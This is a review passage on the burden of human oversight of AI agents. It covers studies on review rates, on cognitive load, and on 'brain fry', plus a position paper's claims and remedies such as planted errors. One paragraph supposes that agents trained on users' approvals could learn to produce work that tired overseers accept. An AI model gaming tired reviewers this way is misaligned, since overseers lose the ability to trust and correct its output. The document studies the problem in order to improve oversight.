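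A system's design greatly affects how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

### Working with AI against working without it

Two experiments compared people using AI with people working unaided. Both used assistants that respond to requests, so neither had people supervise an agent working on its own.

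In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short pieces of Java code and answer questions about them. The students could consult a chatbot while reading half of the pieces, but not while answering the questions. Throughout, they did a detection response task with a vibrating signal.

Students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had the chatbot, even after the researchers excluded periods of typing. Their NASA-TLX ratings and their scores on the questions did not differ significantly. They were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that they understood the code less well and had to work harder to answer.

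The pattern resembles that of the Tesla drivers on Dutch motorways, and the slow responses are just as hard to interpret. The students had to read the code in both conditions, so the chatbot did not take over a manual task. The chatbot gave them a second screen of text to read and compare with the code.

In the other experiment, by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, 60 people did three Python tasks under conditions that included three styles of AI assistance and no AI. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of the paper, people using AI had a lower workload, finished faster and produced more correct code. Stress and fatigue increased across the tasks, and an index of checking effort, based on signs such as failed runs and pauses, statistically explained part of the increase. Checking may therefore tire people even when AI makes each task easier, but the statistical link does not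 prove that checking caused the fatigue.

Workplace reports of exhaustion are harder to interpret. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, covers a study by the consultancy BCG that linked mental fatigue to using too many AI tools that need human oversight. The Harvard Business Review article on the study, excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), adds that some patterns of AI use can reduce burnout. Scientific American describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which employees at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked faster and longer after adopting AI. Such employees could be exhausted from the extra work even if supervising AI is no more tiring than the work it replaced.

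No study described here compared how many errors people caught when doing a job by hand and when supervising an agent doing it, over sessions long enough to tire them. Such a study would be harder to design than one about driving, because a manual driver and a monitoring driver can encounter the same stopped car, but a programmer and an agent make different mistakes. Researchers could get around this by planting the same defects in existing code that the work has to build on in both conditions.

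### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Agents produce more steps than a person can follow, and repeated approvals lead people to stop paying attention. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill to judge it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that tired people accept.

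This position paper reports no new measurements. It draws on older automation research, studies of how people rely on AI, and workers' own accounts. One cited study measured brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, a task quite different from supervising an agent. The harmful training loop is a possibility inferred from how developers train and evaluate AI systems.

The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" also combines loss of skill with loss of attention. Skills fade because a person has stopped practicing, which would happen even if somebody else did the supervising, whereas attention may fall because of the supervising itself. Dissanayake's experiment offers a little evidence on skill loss, because people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at resolving silent defects. But it compared different people at one time, so it could not show whether anyone's skill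 had declined.

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings. Most of the evidence that bears on them comes from other kinds of work:

| Remedy | Example | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a decision before seeing the agent's | Early signs that users dislike systems that curb their reliance on AI |
| Decision design | Ask for approval only where judgment is needed | Reliable warnings kept detection steady in a simulated air traffic task |
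| Behavioral monitoring | Plant known errors and see who catches them | Observers become more cautious about reporting signals when these are rare |
| Training and exercises | Do the task regularly without AI | Ten minutes of manual control improved later monitoring in a flight simulation |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | A 30-minute break restored detection on Mackworth's clock |
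| Role design | Choose overseers with expertise and no stake in approval | Advanced programmers resolved more silent defects than beginners |

Breaks are the least certain to carry over to supervising agents. They help people who have been watching continuously, but someone supervising an agent may already spend much of her time doing something else. Breaks would also do little to help a person who runs the wrong test, which was the most common error in Dissanayake's experiment.

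Planted errors look more promising because they make errors less rare and allow reviewers to get feedback. They would also let an employer measure whether people catch fewer errors in the fourth hour of reviewing than in the first. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees instead of improving the job.
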